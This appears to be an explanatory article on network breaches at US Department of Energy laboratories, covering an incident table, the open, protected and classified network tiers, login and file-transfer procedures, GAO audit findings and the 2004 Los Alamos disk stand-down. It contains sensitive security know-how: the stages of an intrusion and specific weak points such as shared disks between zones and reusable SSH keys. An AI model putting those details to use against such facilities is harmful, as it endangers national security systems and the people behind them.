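# Network breaches at US national laboratories that host supercomputers

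## The laboratories, their supercomputers and the record of break-ins

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. Several began in the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Today their research ranges from particle physics to batteries, and some house the fastest supercomputers in the United States. Since the early 2000s, intruders have repeatedly broken into the laboratories' networks, and investigators have often suspected foreign states.

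DOE owns all seventeen laboratories, but government employees run only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. At each of the other sixteen, a contractor employs the staff and operates the site. The contractor may be a university, a company or a non-profit. UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, and Battelle Energy Alliance runs Idaho. A federal security rule therefore takes effect at these sixteen laboratories only when the contractor carries it out.

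Three of the laboratories exist mainly for nuclear weapons work. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design warheads, and Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE in charge of the weapons. The other fourteen do mostly open science, meaning research intended for publication. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of these, including Oak Ridge, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Pacific Northwest and Jefferson. But the weapons laboratories also publish a great deal of unclassified work, and some of the science laboratories do classified work.

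### The machines

A supercomputer is thousands of processors wired together to work on one problem. Its speed is usually tested by having it solve a very large set of linear equations, and the fastest machines are measured in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations a second. Five machines reached at least one exaflop in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), the summer edition of a twice-yearly world ranking. Three of them are at DOE laboratories: El Capitan at Livermore (1.809 exaflops), Frontier at Oak Ridge (1.353) and Aurora at Argonne, near Chicago (1.012). They rank second, third and fourth, behind LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that took first place from El Capitan. The top ten stayed the same in November, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

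El Capitan belongs to NNSA and does classified work. It mainly supports stockpile stewardship, the programme that keeps nuclear warheads dependable without test explosions, and also runs simulations for Los Alamos and Sandia, according to SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest*. There are also several smaller related systems. MEA Tech Watch describes Livermore's Tuolumne as a companion system for open science, and Sandia's El Dorado as a test system for preparing programs that support the stockpile. HPE (2025), El Capitan's manufacturer, lists another at Livermore called RZAdams. "The Livermore supercomputer" can therefore mean a classified machine or an open one, and a report of a breach there would need to specify which.

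Frontier and Aurora belong to the Office of Science and serve open research. Scientists at universities and companies apply for time on them and log in from their own institutions. Because these machines must admit many outside users over the internet, their exposure differs from that of El Capitan, a classified machine on a network with no internet connection.

### Business networks and research systems

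A laboratory's business network connects its office computers and carries e-mail and personnel and finance records. Its research systems are the supercomputers, computing clusters, experiments and control systems used for scientific work. The same people use both. A physicist reads e-mail on an office computer and may log in to the supercomputer from it, so a stolen office password can put the supercomputer at risk.

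A state that broke into the business network would mostly want to learn who works on what, who holds a security clearance, and who has visited and from where. Mailboxes also hold draft papers, funding proposals and the confidential plans of partner companies. The network also holds passwords that could be used to get into other systems.

An intruder on a weapons laboratory's research systems would most want the simulation programs and their results, because these embody what the United States learned from more than a thousand nuclear tests. A machine used for open research offers less, since most of its output is eventually published in journals. A state might still want unpublished data, export-controlled programs, an industrial partner's designs, or computing time.

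Sabotage is another possible motive. Hartman's 2012 paper from Oak Ridge's neutron source, *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks*, considered this risk after the malicious program Stuxnet destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Hartman thought it unlikely that anyone would aim such a weapon at a particle accelerator, or that spies would look for secrets on its control network, since accelerator staff share their designs openly at conferences. He worried instead that an attack on the laboratory's main network could unintentionally stop the accelerator.

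### How an intrusion proceeds

An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded intruder who pursues a chosen target over a long time. In Hartman's account, the intruder gets into a network, learns from inside how it is laid out and defended, and uses that knowledge to get further in. Security staff usually divide this process into five stages.

An intruder first needs control of one computer, and almost any will do. They can get it through spear phishing, which is deceptive e-mail written for particular people or one organisation, or through a flaw in a machine that faces the internet, such as a web server or a remote-access appliance. Intruders search for such machines in bulk. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the US military cyber force CNMF, describes a scanning platform called QScan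 with more than 200 ready-made attack programs. QScan processed over two million scanning and break-in tasks on a single day in 2024.

Some intruders use a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix is yet available, but they often don't need one. *The Department's Unclassified Cyber Security Program* (2012), from the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, reports that 1,132 of the 1,952 desktop computers auditors checked (58 percent) lacked security fixes that had been available for more than three months.

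During reconnaissance, the intruder uses the first computer to find out which other machines respond, who the administrators are, and where the interesting files are stored. This is hard to spot because much of it resembles ordinary office traffic.

An intruder with an ordinary employee's account can open that employee's files, but an administrator's account would let them install software and read data on many machines. The intruder therefore tries to obtain one, perhaps through a second flaw or by capturing the password of a technician who logs in to fix the infected computer. The most valuable target is the domain controller, the server that checks logins and grants permissions for an organisation's Windows computers. Whoever controls it can create accounts or pose as any user.

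**Lateral movement.** With better credentials, the intruder moves from computer to computer, often through the same remote-login tools that staff use. Poor configuration makes this easier. At one Department of Energy site, the department's Office of Inspector General found a server that accepted connections from any other system without a password. If the intruder crosses from the business network to a research system, it happens at this stage. A firewall between the two can prevent this, as can an enclave, which is a section of the network with its own boundary and access rules. But if the supercomputer accepts the same account and password as the office computers, an intruder who has them can log in as a staff member would.

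During exfiltration, the intruder collects files and copies them out, usually through machines that hide the destination. QTFY, the group behind QScan, also built QTRouter, a network that sent the group's traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial proxy services to blend in with legitimate users' traffic. Such disguises are one reason it takes so long to identify the culprit.

Intruders repeat these stages, returning to reconnaissance each time they reach a new machine, and they may stay for months. Hartman cites server logs that the security company McAfee obtained, in which intrusions at one unnamed DOE laboratory began by July 2006 and lasted at least three months. Some thefts involve few of these stages because the data was on a supplier's computer outside the laboratory.

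### The incidents

Most of what outsiders know about these breaches comes from spokesmen. Route Fifty's *Cyberattacks take two Energy labs offline* (2011) and Dark Reading's *'Sophisticated Cyberattack' Hits Pacific Northwest National Lab* relied on Pacific Northwest's press office. Newsday, Ponca City News' *Cyberattack hits US national lab, nuclear waste site* and Bloomberg Law's *Lab Once Key to God Particle Research Hit by SharePoint Hack* (2025) relied on DOE's press office. Laboratories occasionally publish their own notices, such as Idaho National Laboratory's *November 2023 data breach update* (2023). Hartman is one of the few staff members to describe a breach in technical detail.

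Other accounts are second-hand. Security Magazine's *Hackers accessed systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* relays Politico's reporting, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* describes the breach in one sentence. For the years before 2008, the main sources are press investigations, a congressional hearing and official inquiries.

In the table, "official" means that a government has publicly named the culprit. "Reported" means that the press, a company, a research institute or the culprits themselves have done so. The two Los Alamos cases involved no outside intruder, but they shaped the laboratories' rules on portable media.

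| Date | Laboratory | Way in | Furthest system known | Known loss | Attribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Sandia, among other targets ("Titan Rain") | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported: China | Press |
| July 2004 | Los Alamos | None: classified disks missing from inventory | None | None; the disks never existed | No intruder | Official inquiry |
| Sept 2005 | NNSA service centre, Albuquerque | Unknown | Unclassified computer | Personal data of about 1,500 workers | Unknown | Congressional hearing |
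| July 2006 | One unnamed laboratory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hartman |
| Oct 2006 | Los Alamos | Contractor's employee took material home | Classified system | Classified documents, later recovered | Official: insider | Official inquiry |
| Oct 2007 | Oak Ridge | Spear phishing | Visitor database | Visitors' personal data | Reported: China | Laboratory notice |
| April 2011 | Oak Ridge | Spear phishing | Other laboratory computers | About 1 gigabyte | Reported: China | Hartman; Council on Foreign Relations |
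| July 2011 | Pacific Northwest | Public web server | Domain controller | None made public | Unknown | Staff talk; Dark Reading |
| July 2011 | Jefferson | Unknown | Unknown | None made public | Unknown | Route Fifty |
| 2020 | Sandia, Los Alamos | Tampered SolarWinds software update | Business networks | None made public | Official: Russia | DOE statement; Security Magazine |
| Summer 2022 | Brookhaven, Livermore, Argonne | Fake login pages | None | None found | Reported: Russia | Newsday; Defense Daily's *House Committee Leaders Seek DoE Documents About Russian Hack That Targeted Livermore* |
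| June 2023 | Oak Ridge Associated Universities (a contractor) and a waste site | Flaw in file-transfer software | File-transfer system | Records, extent unclear | Official: criminal group | Ponca City News |
| Nov 2023 | Idaho | Supplier's personnel system | Same system, outside the laboratory | Staff data | Reported: activist hackers | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Sept 2024 | Three unnamed laboratories | Zero-days in an Ivanti appliance | Unknown | Unknown | Official: China-linked group | FBI, NSA and CNMF |
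| July 2025 | Fermilab | Flaws in Microsoft SharePoint | SharePoint servers (attempted) | No sensitive data, per DOE | Reported: China | Bloomberg Law |

No row has a supercomputer in the fourth column. It would be a mistake to conclude that intruders never reached one.

In July 2011 Pacific Northwest's spokesman told Dark Reading that the laboratory had shut down e-mail, SharePoint, the wireless network, voice mail and internet access. This list of services that staff lost doesn't show which systems the intruders had entered. Hartman wrote about accelerator controls and reported that the accelerator ran normally through the April 2011 breach. Oak Ridge also housed Jaguar, then among the three fastest computers in the world, but his paper has no information on whether the breach affected it. DOE told Newsday that it had "not found evidence of information being compromised", but the reliability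 of that statement depends on how complete and accurate the logs available to investigators were.

Disclosure rules probably also skew the record of what was stolen. An organisation that loses Social Security numbers generally has to notify the people they belong to, so the theft becomes public. No such notice is required for a stolen simulation program, which may be part of the reason personal data dominate the known losses.

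The table also covers only a small fraction of incidents. DOE reported nearly 3,000 cyber-related incidents over the four years to 2012, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, and only three rows fall in that period. Most of the 3,000 were presumably minor, but outsiders cannot check because the auditors withheld the sites' names for security reasons. The audit also covered only unclassified systems, and a breach of a classified machine might well be kept secret.

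Some of the basic facts are uncertain. Defense Daily dates the Russian attempt on Livermore to January, when the press reported it, while Newsday puts the campaign in the previous summer. The FBI, NSA and CNMF wrote that QTFY "used zero-day exploits" at three laboratories in September 2024, which The Bureau restated as the group using the flaw to enter them. The Bureau may be right, because the agencies explicitly labelled several other attempts unsuccessful, including QTFY's scan of DOE in May 2018, but not this one. However, they also recorded stolen data in their entry for May 2024 and mentioned none for September.

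The attribution of the attacks is now firmer than the evidence about the damage. According to The Record's *QScan and QTRouter takedown*, the advisory links QTFY to a Nanjing company that does business with China's Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department calls the group state-sponsored. The public learned of the 2024 attacks only in August 2026, almost two years later, so the last rows of the table are the most likely to be incomplete.

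## Separating open, protected and classified networks

A weapons laboratory needs to let university physicists run calculations on its computers over the internet while keeping warhead designs from foreign intelligence services. It therefore divides its computing into tiers, each with its own machines, boundary and limits on what data users may store. The open tier accepts logins from outside and holds work shared with collaborators. The protected tier holds information that is unclassified but not for release, such as personnel records and export-controlled designs. The classified tier has no connection to the internet.

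### The tiers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia

Los Alamos names its networks after colours. *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos* (Mohd-Yusof, 2011) describes a Turquoise network for work with outside partners, a Yellow network that is the default for unclassified computers, and a classified Red network. Yellow is also, in effect, the business network. In *Information Security* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 25,000 devices and 13,000 users on the laboratory's unclassified networks. Two further networks support the laboratory's presence on the internet and let visitors check their e-mail.

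According to Livermore's user guides, the laboratory's Collaboration Zone (CZ) and Restricted Zone (RZ) are unclassified, while its Secure Computing Facility (SCF) is classified and physically isolated from them. Users may keep export-controlled data in either unclassified zone, but only the RZ may hold two kinds of sensitive but unclassified nuclear information, one of which concerns naval reactors. The SCF may hold data up to Secret Restricted Data, the level that generally covers nuclear weapon design.

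The machines in the table come from LLNL's list of its own systems in February 2026 and from its guide to connecting to Los Alamos.

| Laboratory | Tier | Local name | Supercomputers | Where users log in from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Open | Turquoise, or Open Collaborative Network | Chicoma | The internet, through a gateway |
| Los Alamos | Protected | Yellow, or Unclassified Protected Network | Small clusters, as of 2011 | The laboratory, or remotely with approval |
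| Los Alamos | Protected | Restricted Enclave | Rocinante | Livermore's RZ, among other places |
| Los Alamos | Classified | Red, or Secure Restricted Network | Crossroads, Tycho | Classified computers |
| Livermore | Open | Collaboration Zone | Tuolumne, Dane | The internet |
| Livermore | Protected | Restricted Zone | RZAdams, RZHound | The laboratory, or an encrypted link to it |
| Livermore | Classified | Secure Computing Facility | El Capitan, Bengal | Classified computers |

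LLNL's *Getting Access to Tri-lab Machines* lists an unclassified network at Sandia called the SRN and a classified one called the SCN. Most information about Sandia's supercomputers requires a Sandia login, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which machine is on which network. The name "SRN" can also cause confusion because at Los Alamos it means the classified Red network.

At the weapons laboratories, most of the computing power is on the classified tier. The classified El Capitan has a theoretical peak about nine times that of Tuolumne and almost ninety times that of RZAdams. In 2011, Los Alamos had 2.5 petaflops of classified computing and 0.31 petaflops of unclassified computing. An intruder from the internet therefore has no direct route to the largest machines at these sites. Frontier and Aurora lack that protection because they are open machines.

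### Logging in

Suppose a university physicist has an account on Tuolumne. From any computer on the internet, she starts SSH, a program that opens an encrypted text connection to a distant machine. She types her username, then a PIN followed by the code showing on a token that Livermore issued to her. Each code works only once, so a thief who records it can't use it later. SSH then connects her to a login node, a computer that many users share for editing files and preparing work. From there she submits a job to a scheduling program, which runs it on the machine's other nodes. She can log in to one of those nodes only while her own job is running on it.

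To use RZAdams from home, a Livermore employee must first connect to the laboratory's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that makes his computer part of the laboratory's network, and identify himself with the same kind of token. He then starts SSH and enters a different PIN with a code from a second token, which LLNL issues only for the RZ, so someone who stole one token and its PIN could not log in.

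To use El Capitan, a researcher has to sit at a computer on Livermore's classified network, or at another DOE site on SecureNet, a closed network that links classified sites. LLNL's *Access Prerequisites* describes shared offices for people who have no such computer. The login looks much like Tuolumne's and uses the same token with a different PIN.

The classified tier spans several sites, and a person at one may be able to log in at another. For example, a Los Alamos researcher can reach El Capitan, at Livermore, without a Livermore token. The researcher logs in to a classified machine at Los Alamos, obtains a Kerberos ticket (a temporary credential that other machines accept in place of a password), and connects to Livermore by SSH. Mohd-Yusof described the Red network as physically disconnected from any other network, but he presumably meant any network of lower classification.

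Livermore also restricts which way users can move between tiers. According to LLNL's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, users can log in to the CZ from an office desktop or an RZ machine, but nobody can log in to the RZ or use the laboratory's business services from a CZ machine. An intruder who took over the physicist's account on Tuolumne would therefore have no login route from there to RZAdams or the personnel records.

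The boundary gives less protection against an intruder coming from an office desktop. The intruder could not log in to Tuolumne with a stolen password alone, but could wait for the desktop's user to log in and then issue commands through the open connection. Moving between machines inside the CZ would be easier still. Users there may store SSH keys, which are files that replace the PIN and code, and a single key works throughout the zone because its machines share home directories. LLNL does not accept these keys for logins from desktops or the internet.

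Livermore's open supercomputers used to be on the business network. In its bulletin about the move, LLNL said it took them off that network because new collaborations needed a different way to access them, including for foreign nationals from sensitive countries. The laboratory shut the machines down for a day and gave each zone its own home directories. The two zones still shared large temporary disks, and LLNL told users to transfer data between zones by leaving it on those disks.

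The two zones still share some files. One RZ machine can read the CZ's temporary disks "for convenience", and both zones use a common software directory. RZ machines can change that directory, but CZ machines can only read and run what is in it, so an intruder in the CZ cannot tamper with the programs that RZ users run from it. However, an intruder could leave a malicious data file on the CZ's temporary disks and wait for someone in the RZ to open it.

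### Moving files between tiers

Code that researchers developed on Tuolumne, which is unclassified, may eventually need to run on El Capitan, which is classified. Livermore has a File Interchange Service for this, and any user can send files to the classified side once a computer coordinator has approved the account. The service does not accept direct connections from outside the laboratory, even over the VPN, so off-site researchers must first connect to a computer on site. The researcher copies the file into a folder called TO on an unclassified server, and a program sends it across a link that carries data only towards the classified side. The file usually arrives within 15 minutes in a folder called FROM on a classified server, where the researcher logs in to fetch it. Livermore sends no notice of arrival, presumably because the link cannot carry one back.

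The one-way link stops secrets from leaking out through it, but the files it lets in can still be harmful. LLNL makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and Trojan horses, so a malicious program could get in and destroy data or corrupt results, although an attacker would need another route to get any data out.

Files going down take a slower route:

1. The researcher obtains permission from a division leader or department head, stating what kinds of files she will move. She must renew it every year.
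2. She copies the file to a classified server and alerts a derivative classifier, a person authorised to judge whether a document contains classified information.
3. The classifier moves the file to an area that the researcher cannot reach, so she can't replace it after the inspection, and reads a copy on another classified machine.
4. A second classifier confirms the judgement.
5. If both approve, operators write the file to tape and carry the tape to the unclassified server, which takes an hour or two. If they reject it, the software deletes the file and overwrites the space it occupied.

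LLNL tells reviewers to reject anything except text, since a person cannot read a compiled program or a compressed archive. Images and films go through a separate process. Review should catch most honest mistakes, but it is less certain to stop a determined insider, who could hide a secret in a long table of plausible numbers.

Transfers between machines at the same classification level are much easier. A user with accounts at Livermore and Los Alamos can copy files between their classified machines over SecureNet with ready-made scripts. Livermore's instructions do not require a classifier, because the data stays at the same level. An insider with both accounts could therefore gather material from two laboratories before trying to remove any of it.

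### Choices in drawing the boundaries

Los Alamos directs outside logins to the Turquoise network through a single gateway, so its staff can monitor them in one place and shut them off there in an emergency. But the gateway also issues the credentials for the machines behind it, so an intruder who controlled it could probably reach them all. Sandia says visitors to its SRN need two passcodes at the gateway, one from a device that Sandia issues and one from their home laboratory's device. Additional internal boundaries can limit the damage when the outer one fails. They can also keep work going, as they did at Oak Ridge's accelerator in April 2011.

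Gateways slow users down, and laboratories sometimes remove them. Livermore used to make RZ users log in through a gateway, but its current instructions don't mention one. Livermore users also used to go through a gateway to reach Rocinante at Los Alamos, and now connect directly from the RZ. Connecting directly is quicker, but it gives staff one fewer machine on which to notice an intruder.

Carrying a second token for the RZ is inconvenient, but it prevents an intruder from using a stolen CZ login there. LLNL introduced the RZ token so that users would no longer need the ordinary laboratory token for the machines behind the gateway. Sandia's users must have the RZ token, but Los Alamos's users can enter with a Kerberos ticket from their own laboratory. The RZ's security therefore depends partly on Los Alamos's, because an intruder who controlled the system that issues those tickets might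 pose as any Los Alamos employee with a Livermore account.

Many firewalls mainly block incoming connections, so a malicious program that someone has already opened inside the network can still connect out, and its traffic may look like ordinary web browsing. A laboratory can counter this by allowing outbound connections only to approved destinations. That is practical for a control system that communicates with a few known machines, but much harder for an open supercomputer whose users send large results to hundreds of institutions. LLNL asks its users to consult guidelines before they send data to an external location, but this does not stop an intruder who is using a stolen account.

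Some facts become sensitive only in combination. A delivery schedule, a staff list and a set of travel bookings might each be harmless, but together they could show when nuclear material will leave a site. Separating networks into tiers does not protect such combinations well because people generally assign files to tiers one at a time.

GAO's *Information Security* (2009) reported that Los Alamos protects everything on its classified network as Secret Restricted Data, even information that is already public. Users can therefore combine most of what they find there without producing something too sensitive for the network. The laboratory's protected network has no such margin, because a combination of unclassified files could in principle be classified. In 2008 it held companies' trade secrets, export-controlled information, naval propulsion data and Social Security numbers. Livermore's review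 of files moving to less sensitive networks has a similar gap, because its instructions have classifiers judge the files in front of them. A classifier who knows the project might still notice that several releases together reveal more than they should.

### GAO's test of the protected network

For a 2008 review, GAO auditors studied Los Alamos's protected unclassified network, which they called the clear target of sophisticated attacks. From May 2007 to September 2008, they visited the site and compared the laboratory's policies with federal standards. They also tested logins, encryption, monitoring and software settings for flaws that an intruder could use, but did not look for traces of intruders.

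The outer boundary was fairly strong. Laboratory officials said that firewalls and other barriers had blocked more than 10 million probes a month in 2007. To log in, users needed a token, a PIN and a one-time code. But once inside, a user could create a simple password that gave access to files and e-mail without the token. Staff also shared default usernames and passwords for managing some network devices. An intruder who guessed or stole one of these passwords could have bypassed the laboratory's best protection.

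Staff used unencrypted connections to manage the internal firewalls and switches that separated parts of the network. Anyone able to listen to that traffic might have learned the devices' passwords and then changed their settings. The laboratory used Kerberos, but in a version with weak, outdated encryption.

GAO also found that the laboratory's automatic scans for security flaws left out databases and ran without logging in to the machines they checked, a method that misses many flaws. Staff had not installed a critical operating-system fix or several fixes for other programs. The e-mail system accepted attachment types that can install malicious software. Some buildings with network equipment were unsecured and had signs, visible from the street, indicating what was inside, so an intruder might have been able to disrupt the network without using a computer.

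GAO made 52 recommendations. It published 11, which mostly concerned management, including risk assessments, testing and budgets. The other 41 addressed specific technical flaws, and GAO put them in a restricted report.

GAO now lists all eleven public recommendations as implemented, but the evidence for this varies. For one recommendation, the auditors read the laboratory's new procedures, which moved foreign nationals onto a separate collaborative enclave. For another, on managing the settings of all types of computer, the published explanation cites only a letter in which NNSA's administrator wrote that the work was still under way. NNSA also accepted the 41 technical recommendations, but their later status is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Los Alamos encrypted the connections to its firewalls or abolished the simple passwords.

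### Is a disconnected network safe?

GAO's second review covered the Red network, which Los Alamos kept apart from its other systems. About 3,800 people used it on more than 3,900 computers and other devices. Between November 2008 and July 2009, auditors examined five systems that were critical to the laboratory's weapons work. They put the specific flaws and 21 recommendations in a classified report, so the public version describes the problems only in general terms.

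Many of the weaknesses on the classified side resembled those on the unclassified side. The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely, and GAO warned that a malicious insider could guess a colleague's password. Users had access to more than their jobs required. Encryption did not always meet NNSA's rules. The laboratory recorded successful and failed logins but did not record other events that an investigator would need. Its own tests had found 104 weaknesses in the five systems, for which it had not yet written repair plans. GAO's tests found many others that the laboratory had missed.

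The laboratory also did not mark individual files with their classification or keep an inventory of them, so it did not know how many classified documents the network held, what kinds they were, or whether unauthorized people were opening them.

The problems arose partly because each division ran its own networked computers in its own way, and the central security staff had no power to enforce the rules. The laboratory also did not require system administrators to take more specialised training, although all 176 people with special privileges on the five systems had taken the general annual course.

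Disconnecting classified networks appears to offer some protection, since none of the outside intruders in the known breaches is known to have reached one. In two cases, insiders took classified information from Los Alamos. A scientist copied it from laboratory computers onto unmarked disks in 1999, and a contractor's employee took it in 2006. This record is limited evidence, however, because a laboratory with incomplete logs and no inventory might not notice a theft.

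Disconnecting a network from the internet changes who can attack it. An outsider needs an insider, a portable drive or a file that someone will carry in. The 3,800 people with accounts already have access, and GAO concluded that a knowledgeable insider could exploit the weaknesses it had found. A laboratory that relaxes its internal controls because the network is isolated makes such an attack easier.

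After losing track of disks and portable drives, Los Alamos moved more and more information onto its classified network and extended the network from one area to the whole site. This increased what someone with access to the network could reach. From 2001 to 2008, the laboratory spent about $48 million on this expansion, $45 million on the network's core security programme and $322 million on high-performance computing, in 2009 dollars.

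NNSA generally agreed with the findings but said that Los Alamos had improved and the report should reflect it. The auditors declined to add the reported fixes because they had not tested them. GAO has since closed all of its public recommendations on the classified network, listing them as implemented. It did not verify the policies for marking and inventorying files until fiscal year 2014, about five years after the review.

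## Keeping track of disks and drives that carry classified data

A classified network has no connection to the internet, so anyone stealing data from it needs another way to get it out of the building. They could print it, but a disk or flash drive holds far more than a stack of paper and fits in a pocket. Portable media are therefore the main thing a laboratory has to control.

Disks and drives that carry classified data can't simply be banned. In the early 2000s, Los Alamos had too few classified networks, and many of its classified computers weren't networked and depended on disks or removable drives. The weapons laboratories and factories also used such media to exchange data. DOE calls them classified removable electronic media, or CREM. The strictest rules cover "accountable" CREM, which holds Secret Restricted Data, Top Secret information or certain other especially sensitive material.

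### Bar codes, custodians and inventories

A laboratory gives each accountable disk or drive a bar code and records the number in a database. A custodian keeps the media in a safe or vault and periodically checks the contents against the database. If the custodian can't find a listed disk or drive, the laboratory has to assume that someone may have taken it.

This check will not find a disk that nobody registered or reveal that someone borrowed a disk, copied it and put it back.

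Tracking also becomes harder as the collection grows. At its peak, Los Alamos had more than 80,000 accountable pieces in 733 rooms, and about 4,500 employees had direct access to them every day. G. Pete Nanos, then the laboratory's director, gave these figures in testimony published in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). Many custodians worked part-time in the role, had no specific training, and reported to the divisions whose disks they monitored. The laboratory had no single database, so a disk could drop out of the records when it moved between divisions. The University of California, then the managing contractor, required an inventory at least once a year, so a disk could be missing for months before anyone noticed.

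Livermore had the same problem as Los Alamos. Route Fifty's *Energy lab muffed classified computer control* (2003) describes an investigation that found fault with how Livermore inventoried its classified computers and removable media.

### The two missing disks

In 2000, Los Alamos temporarily lost two hard drives that held weapon designs for a nuclear emergency team, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). More classified media went missing in late 2003. The laboratory then counted all its classified media and cut the total to about 35,000 pieces by moving data onto secure networks and destroying the disks, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). In March 2004, it determined that someone had destroyed another disk without the proper paperwork.

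As a more lasting solution, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed in May 2004 that weapons designers move to diskless workstations within five years. These workstations keep files on a central server and give the user no removable drive. The plan appears in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004).

By then the Los Alamos database listed two disks that did not exist. A custodian had issued bar codes for disks that a colleague was expected to make, and had entered the numbers in the database straight away. The colleague's group never made two of the disks and destroyed the unused labels without telling the custodian. The annual inventory in April 2004 should have exposed the error, but two employees falsified the inventory sheet to show that the disks were there.

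On 7 July another inventory failed to find the disks, which the database listed as classified Zip disks belonging to the weapons physics directorate. A week later, a laser accident partially blinded a student. On 15 July Nanos stopped all work with CREM, and the next day he ordered a stand-down, halting work across almost the entire laboratory until managers had checked that it was safe and secure. Laboratory officials said that in both incidents employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened. According to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004), the laboratory suspended 19 people over the disks and four over the laser accident, and Nanos warned staff that "cowboys" who ignored the rules could make the university lose its contract.

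Sandia reported a missing floppy disk that same week, though officials did not believe it held weapons data. On 23 July Abraham ordered every DOE site that used accountable CREM to stop using it from the following Monday. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) sets out the conditions for restarting. Each site had to count all its accountable pieces, hand them to trained custodians and set up a formal checkout process. An independent team then had to confirm that the new rules were in effect, and the Deputy Secretary of Energy had to approve each restart personally. Almost all the sites had restarted within six weeks.

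Los Alamos took much longer to resume work. While staff searched more than 2,000 safes and vaults for the disks, managers and NNSA officials sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. They rated 341 as low-risk, including office work and unclassified computing, and let all of these resume by 18 August. The 18 most hazardous activities, which included work with CREM and nuclear materials, mostly resumed between October and February, and the stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005. The laboratory's supercomputers ran throughout the stand-down, and other laboratories could use them, but Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September.

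Reports that the disks had never existed began circulating in mid-August 2004. The university, NNSA and the FBI investigated separately and reached the same conclusion, which DOE made public on 28 January 2005. Mason's *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed* quotes a memo in which Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow called the difficulty in accounting for classified material "a symptom of a much broader disease of failure to follow procedures".

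### What the stand-down cost

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while NNSA estimated up to $370 million. GAO found that neither figure was accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its employees spent on the stand-down.

On 30 July 2004, NNSA told the laboratory to track the costs of the stand-down. The usual way would have been to create accounting codes to which employees could charge the hours they spent on stand-down activities such as safety training. The laboratory's chief financial officer said this would have required more than 4,000 new codes and taken people away from restarting safely. Managers instead estimated what share of their employees' time went to work at each risk level, and the laboratory multiplied those shares by average pay.

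GAO illustrates the two methods with an imaginary unit that pays its staff $10,000 a day. The staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work, 50 percent on medium-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. The table uses GAO's daily costs, but the numbers of days are invented to show how the difference builds up.

| Stage | Working days | Laboratory's method, per day | NNSA's method, per day |
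|---|---|---|---|
| All work stopped | 20 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work resumed | 60 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low- and medium-risk work resumed | 40 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Total for the period | 120 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |

NNSA counted the whole unit as idle until its last activity resumed. It also added $83 of overhead, such as administration, for every $100 of research labour in fiscal year 2004. That would raise its total for the imaginary unit to about $2.2 million, more than three times the laboratory's.

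The real estimates differ for the same reasons. The laboratory counted $74 million in research labour, $23 million in support labour and $24 million in materials, subcontracts and other expenses. NNSA counted $196 million in research labour, $154 million in support and $20 million in other expenses.

GAO considered the laboratory's figure too low. The figure left out support staff who had returned to work but were serving research groups that had not, and including them would have raised the total to about $155 million. It also left out the time of the 15 people on the board that reviewed restarts, who spent at least four months on the process. Some scientists who could not do their usual experiments wrote papers or caught up on minor projects, and the laboratory may have counted this as normal work.

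NNSA acknowledged that its $370 million figure was too high. It meant the figure as an upper bound, and included some critical activities that had never stopped, as well as staff who had resumed most of their work. But people tended to treat it as the actual cost. Joe Barton, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote in March 2005 that DOE "now estimates" the cost at $370 million.

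In December 2004 NNSA asked the laboratory to correct its employees' time records back to 1 October. The laboratory replied that this would take 16,104 hours and cost $1.6 million, and NNSA dropped the request. That cost was little more than 1 percent of the laboratory's own estimate. But employees might not have remembered their hours accurately, and the corrections would have missed the first eleven weeks, including the days in July when almost all work stopped.

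Both estimates consist largely of salaries that the government would have paid anyway, so they mostly measure lost working time. Nanos testified that the stand-down needed no new funds. Neither estimate includes the cost of fixing 3,047 problems that the laboratory put off until after the restart, or the unknown future cost of delays. Sandia could not build 300 planned neutron generators, which are components of nuclear weapons, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. But almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers.

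The other DOE sites reported spending $13.2 million on their own CREM stand-downs, but most of them had estimated their costs too.

### Who paid

NNSA paid the University of California $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million for managing the laboratory in fiscal year 2004, down from $6.8 million the year before. The university normally received a flat $3.5 million plus a performance bonus, so it lost the entire bonus and part of the flat fee. *Los Alamos missing disks never existed* (Hoffman, 2005) reports that the reduction was the largest ever for a national laboratory. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico called it unreasonable and accused NNSA of giving in to bad headlines.

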